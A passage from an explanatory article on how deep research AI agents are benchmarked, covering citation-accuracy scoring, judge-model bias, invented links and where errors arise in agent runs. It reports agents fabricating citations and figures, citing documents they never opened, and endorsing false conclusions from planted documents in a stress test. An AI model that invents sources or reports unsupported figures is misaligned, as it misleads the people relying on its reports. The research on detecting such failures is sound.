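4. A program adds up the weighted marks and compares the two totals:

quality score = 100 × report's marks ÷ (report's marks + reference's marks)

A report as good as the reference scores 50. If the judge gives the asthma report 8 and the reference 9, the score is 100 × 8 ÷ 17, or about 47. A report with half the reference's marks still gets 33, so gaps between agents look smaller than they are. The researchers compare each report with a reference because a judge that reads one report at a time tends to give everything high marks. Google's deep research agent, rather than an expert, wrote the reference reports in April 2025, so a score of 50 means one Gemini model rated the report as good as another Gemini model's.

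The citation score, called FACT, ignores the quality of the writing:

1. A cheaper model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, finds each claim that has a link and pairs the claim with the link. If several sentences state the same fact and cite the same page, it keeps one.
2. A program downloads the text of each cited page.
3. Gemini 2.5 Flash decides whether the text supports the claim, yes or no.

Citation accuracy is the share of a report's pairs that pass. The benchmark averages it over all reports, counting a report without citations as zero. It also measures effective citations, the average number of pairs that pass per report.

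Suppose the asthma report has ten cited claims, each with one link, and the linked pages support eight of them. Its citation accuracy is 80%, and it has eight effective citations. One of the two unsupported claims is that hospital admissions fell by 18%, but the page it cites is about air quality and doesn't mention hospitals.

Suppose the agent writes the same ten sentences but leaves the links off the two unsupported ones. The program finds eight pairs and all eight pass, so citation accuracy rises to 100% while the number of effective citations stays at eight. The 18% figure is still unsupported, and the official no longer has a link to check it against. Adding twenty more claims without links would change neither number. Citation accuracy therefore measures precision, and the benchmark has no measure of recall.

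### How far apart the two scores can be

Du and colleagues tested the agents in April and May 2025, so the scores below describe products that companies have since replaced.

| System | Quality | Citation accuracy | Effective citations per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 48.9 | 81.4% | 111.2 |
| OpenAI's deep research | 47.0 | 78.0% | 40.8 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 42.3 | 90.2% | 31.3 |
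| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 40.7 | 93.7% | 32.5 |
| Perplexity Sonar Reasoning Pro | 40.2 | 39.4% | 8.4 |
| Perplexity Sonar Reasoning | 40.2 | 48.7% | 11.3 |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 38.9 | 78.7% | 14.7 |
| Perplexity Sonar | 34.5 | 74.4% | 8.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 28.5 | 94.0% | 9.8 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the most accurate citations of the 16 systems tested and the lowest quality score. OpenAI's agent came second on quality, but more than a fifth of its citations were unsupported. But accuracy is easier to achieve with few citations. Gemini's average report contained over 100 supported citations and roughly 25 unsupported ones, and a reader might still prefer it to a report with ten citations, all supported.

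The best-measured case of quality and citation accuracy diverging is in Perplexity's Sonar family. Sonar Reasoning scored 5.6 points higher than plain Sonar on quality but 26 points lower on citation accuracy. Sonar Reasoning Pro scored slightly higher than Sonar Pro on quality, with half the citation accuracy. All four models did the same tasks within two days, with the same search setting and the same judges. Some of the gap could come from the software that converted each model's citations to a common format, and the models may differ in more than how they reason. Even so, anyone choosing by quality score within either pair would have picked the model with the lower citation accuracy.

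The quality score can't reflect this difference, because the judge sees neither the citations nor the pages. An unfounded figure, such as the 18% fall in admissions, may even raise the insight score by making the analysis look more precise, unless the reference report contradicts the figure.

A later experiment on the same tasks found larger gaps, though they are harder to interpret. In *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025), the AI Agent Team at OPPO, a Chinese phone maker, had seven experts rewrite the 100 tasks with explicit requirements for length, scope and format. The team then ran the agents through the agents' developer interfaces and calculated both scores again.

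| Agent | Quality, original tasks | Quality, rewritten tasks | Citation accuracy, original tasks | Citation accuracy, rewritten tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 48.9 | 51.0 | 81.4% | 57.1% |
| OpenAI's deep research (o3) | 47.0 | 46.3 | 78.0% | 66.0% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 42.3 | 41.6 | 90.2% | 5.3% |

Quality hardly changed, but citation accuracy fell for all three agents. Perplexity's drop to 5.3% is too extreme to take at face value, because it also averaged 29 supported citations per report in the same results. Under the original formulas, both figures can be right only if at least one report contained more than 550 cited claims, whereas its reports in the first test averaged about 35. Something other than weak evidence, such as a fault in extracting or downloading the links, probably explains much of the drop. The declines for Gemini and OpenAI are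 more believable. The OPPO team thinks the harder tasks are the likely cause, but the agents and the web had also changed between the two tests.

*DREAM* (2026) reports a citation score that penalises missing citations. On the English half of DeepResearch Bench, two of three open agents scored close to zero (4.78 and 1.03) because they rarely cited a source for a claim. One of these two, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, wrote the most factually accurate reports of the three, but its readers would have had little help in telling which claims were true.

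### DRACO: tasks from real use

Perplexity published *DRACO*, a second major benchmark for reports, in February 2026. (It is unrelated to the study of changing rubrics with the same name.) The company announced the benchmark alongside an upgrade to its deep research agent, according to TestingCatalog's *Perplexity launches advanced deep research for max users* (2026). The HBS AI Institute lists a Harvard Business School professor and Perplexity staff as the benchmark's authors.

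The 100 tasks began as real requests to Perplexity's agent. The developers sampled 1,000 difficult ones from September and October 2025, choosing cases where the user had reacted badly to an answer. A language model then removed personal information and made the requests more specific. For instance, a few words about transporting medicines without electricity became a brief from a buyer in West Africa, with four cities and three kinds of supplier to compare. Another filter kept only tasks on which several experts would largely agree about what makes a good answer. The finished tasks are therefore clearer than what people type and probably include fewer questions that experts dispute.

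Twenty-six experts wrote the rubrics with a language model. The average task has 39 criteria, about half of them on facts. The score works much like DR Tulu's rubric reward, except that the judge marks each criterion as either met or unmet, and no report can score below zero. Penalties can be severe, with a weight of −500 for the most dangerous medical advice.

| Share of available marks | Perplexity (Opus 4.6) | Claude Opus 4.6 with search | Gemini Deep Research | OpenAI's deep research (o3) |
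|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 67.9% | 57.9% | 54.9% | 51.4% |
| Breadth and depth | 66.0% | 57.3% | 59.9% | 51.4% |
| Presentation | 90.3% | 73.8% | 87.1% | 63.2% |
| Citation quality | 64.6% | 56.2% | 51.5% | 45.8% |
| Overall | 70.5% | 59.8% | 59.0% | 52.1% |

Perplexity's agent came first, and no system beat its scores of 65% for citation quality and 68% for factual accuracy. The best scores were lowest on these two measures. An older version of the same agent reached 73% for breadth and depth, and the best score for presentation was 90%.

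The rubrics for factual accuracy list about 20 facts per task that a good report should state, and a report loses the same marks for omitting one as for getting it wrong. A score of 68% therefore doesn't mean that a third of the report's statements were false. Fewer than one factual criterion per task describes an error, so a false statement that no expert anticipated usually doesn't lower the score. Citation quality mostly measures whether the report cites suitable primary sources, unlike citation accuracy in DeepResearch Bench, and the judge doesn't open the links.

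Perplexity's role could have biased the results in either direction. Experts had to revise a task or its rubric whenever Perplexity's own agent scored above 90% on it, and this happened to about 45% of tasks. These revisions made the test harder for Perplexity in particular, as did choosing requests that had gone badly. On the other hand, Perplexity ran the Claude models with a prompt that asked for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence level. That format suits a BrowseComp question better than a report, and it may have lowered Claude's scores for depth and presentation.

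Tests by others have put OpenAI's agent ahead of Perplexity's. OpenAI's agent scored higher on quality in both versions of DeepResearch Bench and covered more of the required content in *DRBench Pro* (2026), a November benchmark for professional research. But *DRBench Pro* tested Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research, not the agent on Perplexity's website running on Claude Opus 4.6, so the results may all be correct for the versions tested.

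### Agreement with human experts

Du and colleagues compared their quality judge with people on the 50 Chinese tasks. Three experts scored reports by four agents on each task, giving 300 pairs of reports. The judge's scores favored the same report as the experts' average scores in 71.3% of pairs, and the experts agreed with one another in 68.4%.

This doesn't show that the judge is better than an expert, because the difference is only about nine pairs, and matching the average of three people is easier than matching one person, since their quirks partly cancel out. The judge improved on a model that was simply asked for a score, which matched the experts in 58.9% of pairs. The paper also reports a correlation of 0.995 between the judge's scores and the experts', but this compares only four averages, one for each agent. On single tasks the correlation was about 0.60, even after the researchers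 dropped 13 tasks on which the experts disagreed too much.

The experts may also have missed the errors that matter most to the official. They spent about an hour and a half on each task, or about 22 minutes per report, which is too little time to open dozens of links. Their agreement with the judge is good evidence that its scores reflect what a specialist finds convincing on a careful read, but weak evidence that they reflect accuracy.

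Narrower questions seem to produce closer agreement between model and human graders. OPPO's study gave each rewritten task a checklist of three to five items and compared Gemini 2.5 Flash's verdicts with those of four experts. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the agreement was 0.80 for one agent and 0.87 for another. Agents also ranked differently on the checklist than on the quality score. Tongyi DeepResearch came last of 13 on quality but passed 67.5% of the checklist items, more than the Gemini agent's 63.0%.

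The citation judge's task is simpler, and Du and colleagues checked its performance on 100 claims with links. It accepted 96% of the claims that people considered supported and rejected 92% of those they considered unsupported. With these error rates, a report with a true citation accuracy of 80% would score about 78%, so the judge's mistakes can't explain the large differences between agents.

### How much depends on the judge

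Perplexity chose Gemini 3 Pro as DRACO's main judge on the basis of an internal comparison with human graders that it hasn't published. It also had two other models grade the same reports:

| System | Gemini 3 Pro as judge | GPT-5.2 as judge | Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (Opus 4.6) | 70.5% | 50.4% | 75.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with search | 59.8% | 42.7% | 70.1% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 59.0% | 37.8% | 61.4% |
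| OpenAI's deep research (o3) | 52.1% | 31.7% | 49.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 46.7% | 31.9% | 58.7% |

The best agent's reports scored between 50% and 76%, depending on the judge. Perplexity calls the ranking stable, and the top four places (two of them Perplexity's) stayed the same. Lower down, OpenAI's agent beat Claude Opus 4.5 by 5 points when Gemini 3 Pro was the judge, but lost by 9 when Claude Sonnet 4.5 was. Claude Opus 4.6's lead over Gemini's agent was also largest with another Claude model as judge and smallest with a Gemini model. These results are consistent with judges favouring models from their own family, but two families are too few to establish that.

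Newer scores look much higher. Steel.dev's *DRACO* leaderboard, last updated in June 2026, lists Claude Mythos 5 at 86.4%, a score Anthropic measured with Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge. With the same judge, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 77.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 80.4%, so Anthropic's models seem to be improving, at least as scored by that judge. But Opus 4.8 scored only 58.8% when another company, OpenRouter, tested it with a Gemini model as the judge and a somewhat different set-up. Mythos 5's score therefore can't be compared with the 70.5% that Perplexity published.

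Anthropic says in its September 2026 system card that Gemini 3 Pro is no longer available, so nobody can now repeat the original test exactly. It also warns that its own DRACO scores aren't directly comparable with Perplexity's.

Judges may also favour long reports. Nearly 90% of DRACO's criteria reward something that the report includes, so adding a page can raise the score and seldom lowers it. However, Perplexity's winning version produced fewer than 9,000 tokens per task, compared with about 25,000 for OpenAI's agent and about 22,000 for Gemini's. These agents differ in many other ways, and the counts may include hidden reasoning. A proper test would be to pad a report with repetitive text and see whether its score went up.

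### Pages that change or block the checker

A citation checker has to download each page again, sometimes weeks after the agent read it. By then a hospital may have revised its admissions figures, and a correct citation will look wrong. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) lists obstacles agents meet when opening pages, including missing pages, formats they can't read, and sites that block automated visitors, which can block the checker too.

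Suppose three of the eight pages that support the asthma report's claims don't load for the checker. If it counts them as failures, citation accuracy falls from 80% to 50%. If it leaves them out, five of the remaining seven claims pass, or 71%, even though the report hasn't changed. DeepResearch Bench's published formulas allow only "support" or "not support", with no verdict for a page that didn't load. Researchers who train their own agents can avoid the problem by saving the text that the agent read, as Zhang and colleagues did for their citation-aware reward, but someone checking a report from ChatGPT or Gemini usually has only the links.

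## How often citations and facts are wrong, and how they can be checked

Suppose the asthma report states that children's hospital admissions fell by 12% after a city introduced its low-emission zone, and cites a web page. The citation can fail in three ways:

1. The page doesn't exist. The link looks like the address of a hospital's annual report, but the hospital never published anything there.
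2. The page exists but doesn't support the claim. It is a real annual report, but it counts patients of all ages together and has no figure for children.
3. The page supports the claim, but the claim is false. The annual report does give 12%, because whoever compiled it left out a month of admissions.

A program can find most missing pages by trying the links, but finding an unsupported claim requires reading the cited page. Neither check would catch the false 12%, because the agent repeated its source correctly. To find that error, someone would have to compare the source with other evidence.

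### Links to pages that don't exist

In April 2026, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, published an audit of the links that commercial systems cite. They used responses that ten systems from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already written for the 100 tasks of DeepResearch Bench. Two of the systems were deep research agents, and the other eight were ordinary language models with web search. Together they supplied 23,269 links. (The abstract gives 53,090, but that figure covers the whole dataset, including 13 systems that the researchers left out.)

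A program requested each page and counted the link as dead if the server returned an error or didn't respond. It made an exception for the error code that sites often send to automated visitors, because those pages usually work for people. It then looked up each dead link in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. If the archive had a copy, the page had once existed and later gone offline. If not, the researchers counted the link as invented.

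| System | Links per task | Dead links | Invented links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 6.4 | 7.8% | 3.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 17.4 | 8.5% | 3.2% |
| OpenAI's deep research | 41.2 | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 24.3 | 5.4% | 4.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 16.1 | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4.1 with search | 3.4 | 5.4% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini with search | 3.0 | 7.4% | 7.4% |
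| GPT-4o mini with search | 4.0 | 8.7% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o with search | 3.9 | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 113.1 | 18.5% | 13.3% |

The archive doesn't save every page, so a real page that disappeared before anyone archived it counts as invented. These gaps raise the invented share, although the researchers describe their figures as lower bounds. The responses also dated from spring 2025, which gave real pages time to disappear.

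Even so, some of the models most likely invented links. The four GPT models with search produced roughly 110 dead links between them, and the archive had no copies of any, compared with about 65% of the dead links from OpenAI's agent. If the GPT models' dead links had once been real pages, the archive should have had at least a few of them.

Rao and colleagues found that two agents invented links 10.7% of the time, compared with 4.8% for eight search-enabled models. They conclude that agents invent links more often, but the audit can't establish this for agents in general because it covers only two, and their results point in opposite directions. Nearly three quarters of the agents' links came from Google's Gemini agent, which had by far the worst rate and did worse than Google's own search-enabled models. OpenAI's agent did better than OpenAI's search-enabled models and had a lower rate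 than six of the eight search-enabled models overall.

A reader may care more about the number of invented links than the rate. Gemini's agent averaged about 15 invented links per report and OpenAI's about 1.4. GPT-4o with search had a higher rate than OpenAI's agent, but it cited so few pages that it averaged only about one invented link per three answers.

The researchers suggest that OpenAI's agent may have cited only pages it had visited. OpenAI did prevent the agent from constructing arbitrary web addresses or navigating to them, but it did this to stop attackers from stealing a user's data by hiding it in a link. OpenAI didn't state in its system card whether the restriction covered links in the finished report.

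### Dead links by field

To compare fields, Rao and colleagues tested three search-enabled models on ExpertQA, a set of 2,177 questions that experts wrote about their own subjects. The models supplied 168,021 links, of which 8.2% were dead. That share includes links to pages that once existed, and none of the three models is a deep research agent.

| Field | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | All three models |
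|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theology | 10.2% | 11.7% | 11.3% | 11.4% |
| Classical studies | 7.6% | 13.8% | 7.1% | 11.1% |
| Healthcare and medicine | 5.3% | 7.1% | 17.4% | 10.8% |
| Psychology | 4.6% | 8.6% | 14.7% | 10.2% |
| Economics | 3.9% | 7.4% | 6.1% | 6.2% |
| Business | 3.0% | 6.6% | 5.0% | 5.4% |

The health official works in one of the worse fields, but the choice of model matters more there than the field. Claude's rate in medicine was more than three times Gemini's. The researchers suggest that medical pages often go offline because guidelines change and health organisations rebuild their websites.

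The field rates may partly measure the search tools rather than the models. For ExpertQA, the researchers took the links from each company's record of search results and sources, not from the text of the answers. An out-of-date search index could therefore raise a model's rate even if the model never invented a link.

### A tool that removes dead links

Rao and colleagues also released a small program called urlhealth, which a model can run on its own citations. It labels each link as working, dead but archived, probably invented, or unknown. If a link fails, the model can look for another source and check again.

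They tested the tool with the same three models on 435 ExpertQA questions:

| Model | Dead links without the tool | Dead links with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% |

These are improvements by factors of 26, 79 and 6. But between 10% and 20% of the links that the models proposed were classed as "unknown", usually because a site blocked the program or limited its requests. The table doesn't count any of these as dead. The researchers opened 600 unknown links from an earlier test in a real browser and found that 11% were dead. If a similar share of the unknown links here were dead, they would add about 1.5 to 2 percentage points to each figure in the last column. The tool would still have removed most of the dead links.

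The model also has to act on the tool's results. A much smaller model, GPT-5 nano, ran the checks but kept proposing links that had already failed, sometimes through 14 rounds of correction. In its final answers, 7.5% of the links were still dead.

The researchers didn't test the tool on a deep research agent, although nothing seems to prevent an agent from using it. More importantly, urlhealth checks only whether a page exists. If a model replaces an invented link to a hospital report with a working link to the hospital's home page, the link passes, but the official still can't find the 12% figure there.

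### Real pages that don't support the claim

Newer models rarely cite dead links, but unsupported claims remain common. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 130 research questions from DeepResearch Bench and BrowseComp. The models had web search and were told to cite their sources. For each cited claim, a program checked whether the link worked, and a judge model assessed whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the claim. Results for seven of the models are below.

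| Model | Links that work | Pages on the right topic | Claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

GPT-5.4 had the most reliable links in the table but the second-lowest share of supported claims. A reader who only checked that a few of its citations led to working pages on the right subject would have learned almost nothing about whether the claims were supported.

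The support figures are probably too low, partly because the researchers' program applied a citation at the end of a passage to every earlier sentence in the passage that had no citation. Suppose the asthma report explains in one sentence why diesel fumes irritate the lungs, gives the fall in admissions in the next, and cites the hospital only for the admissions. The program would also test the sentence about diesel fumes against the hospital's page, and that sentence would fail. The judge also marked uncertain cases as unsupported.

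Even a much higher rate leaves errors in most long reports. Suppose a report has 60 cited claims, and each has a 90% chance of being supported by its page:

expected unsupported claims = 60 × 0.1 = 6

chance that every claim is supported = 0.9⁶⁰ ≈ 0.002, or 0.2%

To have an even chance of producing a 60-claim report with no unsupported claims, an agent would need to support each claim about 98.9% of the time. In DeepResearch Bench, the OpenAI and Gemini agents did so about 80% of the time, which would leave about 12 of the 60 claims unsupported.

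The 0.2% holds only if the failures are independent, and they often won't be. If the agent misreads a study it uses for six claims, all six may fail together. In an extreme case, the 60 claims come from ten sources, six claims each, and the agent has a 10% chance of misreading each source and getting all six claims wrong. The expected number of failures is still six, but the chance of a report with no failures rises to 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The reports that do have failures would have more of them on average.

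Checking only a few citations can miss unsupported claims. If six of the 60 claims are unsupported and the official checks ten at random, there is a 32% chance of finding none of the six. With 20 checks, the chance is still about 8%. It makes more sense to start with the claims that the decision depends on, such as the 12%.

### Whether a cheap model can check citations

A judge model can check all 60 citations, but it makes mistakes too. In July 2026, Leung, Lumer and colleagues tested eight judges in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* Both this team and Onweller and colleagues work at the accounting and consulting firm PwC.

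They began with one long document about 25 topics, from calculus to beekeeping, and put errors into about 60% of its cited claims. For example, they described a Taylor series, which is used to approximate functions, as a finite sum, while the cited textbook defines it as an infinite one. The document paired claims with citations 624 times. For each pair, the judges had to decide whether the cited page was relevant and whether it supported the claim, for a total of 1,248 decisions.

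Six models proposed the reference labels, and a person reviewed them all and settled the 378 decisions on which the models disagreed. The table gives each judge's agreement with the final labels on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Correcting for chance matters because only 18.4% of the pairs counted as supported, so a judge that rejected every pair would match more than 80% of the labels.

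| Judge | Cost relative to the cheapest | Agreement on relevance | Agreement on support |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 1.8 | 0.46 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2.1 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.5 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9 | 0.34 | 0.63 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 | 0.46 | 0.62 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49 | 0.55 | 0.70 |

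Cheap judges did about as well as expensive ones. The differences between the eight judges on support are small enough to be due to chance. GPT-5-mini did best on relevance and Claude Opus 4.6 did best on support, but both had an advantage because they were among the six models that had proposed the labels. On the disputed decisions, GPT-5-mini still did best on relevance, but GPT-5.4-mini beat Opus 4.6 on support.

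When the judges checked whether citations supported their claims, their main weakness was being too strict. They rejected between 18% and 47% of the citations that did support their claims. They were better at catching the planted errors, rejecting about 86% of the subtlest kinds and nearly all of the most obvious.

For someone checking a report, this is the safer kind of mistake, but it creates extra work. GPT-5.4-mini wrongly rejected the fewest good citations and GPT-OSS-120B the most. Their published scores imply that they accepted about 14% and 2% of the bad ones. With those rates, this is what would happen to a report with 54 supported claims and six unsupported ones:

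| Judge | Good citations rejected | Bad citations rejected | Bad citations missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 25 | 6 | 0 |

The official would have to read about 15 pages with the first judge and 31 with the second, instead of 60. Either judge would help the official choose which pages to read, but most of the citations it rejected would be fine. The error rates come from a single document with deliberate mistakes, so they may not hold for the mistakes agents make on their own.

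Strict judges also make it hard to interpret the support figures from Onweller and colleagues. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 54%. If their judge made errors at the same rates as GPT-5.4-mini, the true figure would be about 59%, but at GPT-OSS-120B's rates it would be close to 100%. The differences between models are more informative than the scores themselves, because every model was graded by the same method.

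Judging what kind of mistake an agent has made is harder than accepting or rejecting a citation. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5-mini sorted sentences into categories such as invented, uncited and insufficiently cited. Its label matched the human label for 76% of 50 sentences.

### KPMG's withdrawn report

In October 2025, the consulting firm KPMG published a report on how companies use AI agents to serve customers. GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations*, an investigation from June 2026, found that only 5 of the KPMG report's 45 citations accurately identified a real source. Another 28 had altered details, such as a wrong title or author, and 12 were too vague to trace. GPTZero sells software that detects false citations, so it benefits from such findings, but the Financial Times verified these, according to Moon's *A report on the benefits of AI*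 (2026).

GPTZero also checked whether the 33 traceable sources supported KPMG's claims. It judged that 12 did, 7 did in part and 14 did not. Only one of the five accurate citations fully supported its claim. In another case, KPMG cited a page about "agents" at the telecoms company KPN, but those agents were human staff.

KPMG removed the report after UBS, Britain's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London disputed its claims about them, The Indian Express reported. The company said it was reviewing how the report came to be published.

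None of these sources identifies the tool KPMG's authors used. GPTZero suspects an AI research tool because of the pattern of errors. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* lists both the system and the extent of AI involvement as unconfirmed. The errors could have come from an ordinary chatbot, or from people editing its output, so the case is not evidence about deep research agents.

KPMG's report may still cause errors in deep research agents' work. According to GPTZero, ChatGPT and Gemini have cited it in their answers. The report claimed that Emirates airline passengers could change their flights through a chatbot called Sara, but Sara is a robot that can't change bookings. If an agent repeated the claim and cited KPMG, the citation would pass a check of whether the source supports the claim, because KPMG did publish it.

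### False claims from pages that support them

In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how easily a false source can mislead an agent. For each of the 100 tasks in DeepResearch Bench, they chose a false conclusion and had a model write documents supporting it. They added these documents to the material the agents could find, without publishing them on the web. They tested two open agent frameworks, each with three models, and Gemini Deep Research.

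An average of 54.7% of the reports endorsed the false conclusion when there was a planted document, and none did without one. Moving the document down the list of search results hardly lowered the rate. In the open frameworks, it was 66.2% when the document was near the top and 64.5% when it was near the bottom.

The agents' models could recognise the documents as misleading. The researchers had kept only documents that five models with web search all rejected when asked to verify them, and those five included the three models later used in the open agents. A model may therefore detect a false source when its only task is to check it, but rely on the same source while researching something else.

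The researchers tried telling the agents to treat every source as unverified until they found independent support, and having a second agent check the finished report claim by claim. Fewer reports endorsed the false conclusion when the researchers used either measure or both, but some still did.

These rates come from a stress test, so they don't measure how often ordinary reports contain false claims. The researchers made sure the agents encountered a false document, which by default looked like a research paper from a respected institution. An official asking about low-emission zones may never encounter anything so convincing, though an industry group's misleading study could have a similar effect.

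### OpenAI's test of facts

A test with known answers can measure false claims directly. OpenAI tested its first deep research agent on PersonQA, whose questions cover 18 categories of facts about people. The last two rows of the table are calculated from OpenAI's figures, assuming that questions the model declined to answer were counted as neither correct nor false.

| | GPT-4o | o1 | o3-mini | Deep research |
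|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50% | 55% | 22% | 86% |
| False | 30% | 20% | 15% | 13% |
| No answer | 20% | 25% | 63% | 1% |
| False, as a share of answers given | 38% | 27% | 41% | 13% |

The agent gave false answers slightly less often than o3-mini did, even though it answered nearly every question and o3-mini declined most of them. Web access probably explains much of this, since an agent can look up a person's birthplace instead of recalling it.

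OpenAI found that the 13% overstates the agent's error rate, because some of the answers in the test were out of date. For example, the agent might be marked wrong for correctly listing more children for a well-known person than the answer key did. OpenAI didn't publish a corrected figure. The result also covers only single facts about people, which are easier to get right than an account of what caused a fall in admissions.

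Answering nearly every question works well when the agent can find almost all the answers, but it is riskier when the evidence doesn't exist. When the correct answer in OpenAI's stereotype test was "unknown", the agent chose it only 63% of the time, compared with 97% for GPT-4o and 96% for o1. If no one has measured childhood asthma admissions in the official's city, an agent with this habit may produce a figure anyway.

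## Where in a run the errors begin

If a report says childhood asthma admissions fell by 12% when nobody has measured such a fall, the reader sees the error only in the final text. It may have begun much earlier, when the agent planned the wrong search, misread a page or took a careless note. The fix depends on where the error began, because improving the agent's writing won't help if its search found nothing.

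### One failure at each step

Some errors begin in planning. An agent called AFM, asked to rank the ten leading research groups in quantum networking, described in detail how to produce such a ranking but named no groups. The example comes from *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?*, in which the OPPO team also sorted the failures in about 1,000 reports into 14 types.

**Searching.** Another agent in that collection, OpenManus, had to review research from 2016 to 2025 on how genes move between species. Most of the sources it cited were from 2015 or earlier.

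Errors can begin when an agent reads its sources. Google's agent, for example, estimated the Chinese market for carbon contact strips, the parts through which metro trains draw current. It found and cited a 2023 paper on how these strips wear on the Guangzhou metro, but it took the replacement rate for its estimate from a 2017 report on high-speed trains.

**Note-taking.** *IterSynth* (2026) describes an agent that keeps a running summary of its findings. The summary sometimes included two things and their properties but not how they were related, so the agent answered wrongly even though it had found every fact it needed. In the asthma run, the agent might note that London introduced a zone and that admissions fell by 12%, but not that the 12% figure came from Berlin.

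**Hand-over between agents.** Hirsch and colleagues followed one claim through three stages of a system. A search tool summarised some articles about a new US Space Force office and added that the office would put its tracking data into shared databases, which none of the articles said. A researcher agent repeated the claim with links to the articles, and the orchestrator copied the claim and the links into the report. Neither agent distorted what it received, but the report cited real articles that didn't support the claim.

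**Writing.** Yu and colleagues describe an agent that had to find out whether an airport with 500,000 passengers a year measurably benefits its region. Its report gave precise figures, such as 18,377 jobs at one airport, and cited documents it had never managed to open.

Agents are more likely to make errors at some steps than at others. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, collected 2,790 runs on questions with short answers. They divided each run into stretches with a single purpose, such as searching or checking a source. Experts then marked the stretches in which the agent introduced or relied on a mistaken or unsupported claim. Failed searches and abandoned guesses did not count as errors.

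Agents spent many stretches of their runs searching but made relatively few errors there. They went wrong much more often when choosing between candidate answers or finalising one. Of the runs that ended in a correct answer, 36.9% contained an error, which an outcome reward would have reinforced along with the rest of the run.

### A check of whole runs

In January 2026, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, tested six agents by checking their visible steps as well as their reports. They distinguished four types of failure:

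1. A grounding failure is a claim that the sources don't support. If no page in the run supports it, it is a fabrication. If the cited page doesn't support it but another page in the run does, it is a misattribution.
2. A noise-induced failure means that the agent found relevant material but neglected it.
3. An intent failure means that the agent ignored one of the user's conditions or took a step that didn't fit the request.
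4. A propagation failure is a step that builds on an earlier false claim.

They made the test deliberately hard. From 322 candidate questions, they chose the 75 on which two open agents had failed most by these measures. They then altered 25 questions with short answers so that no answer existed, for example by changing a date. The rates below therefore describe a stress test and not ordinary use.

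| Agent | Fabricated claims | Misattributed claims | Neglect score | Steps off the request | Conditions ignored | Steps built on a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 11.0% | 11.0% | 27.6 | 0.4% | 18.8% | 1.1% |
| OpenAI | 14.6% | 7.5% | 31.5 | 3.9% | 4.2% | 0.6% |
| Perplexity | 9.8% | 12.2% | 39.1 | 3.1% | 18.4% | 0.2% |
| Qwen | 11.5% | 11.4% | 23.5 | 1.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |
| Grok | 15.1% | 12.6% | 48.1 | – | – | – |
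| Salesforce (open) | 10.6% | 21.4% | 9.9 | 2.2% | 28.5% | 0.9% |

Grok doesn't show its plans, so the researchers couldn't score them.

The neglect score is not a percentage of anything the agent wrote. A program groups the retrieved passages by topic and ranks the groups by relevance to the question. Each group that the agent ignored adds a penalty:

penalty = passages in the group × lower-ranked groups that the agent used ÷ the group's rank

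Suppose the second-ranked group has four passages about hospital admissions, and the agent ignores it but uses ten groups that are less relevant. The penalty is 4 × 10 ÷ 2 = 20. The score is the total penalty as a percentage of the worst possible total.

No agent did best on every measure. OpenAI's agent ignored the fewest conditions but had the second-highest fabrication rate. Salesforce's agent neglected the least material, perhaps because it retrieved less, but it misattributed about a fifth of its claims.

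The fabrication rates are uncertain. On two standard collections of labelled claims, the researchers' checker was right 95% and 87% of the time, so its mistakes could make up a sizeable part of a 10% or 15% rate. The researchers told it to accept doubtful claims, which should lower the rates. They also had to reconstruct the commercial agents' runs from what appeared on screen. For OpenAI's agent, that included reasoning summaries written by a second model, which could have introduced errors.

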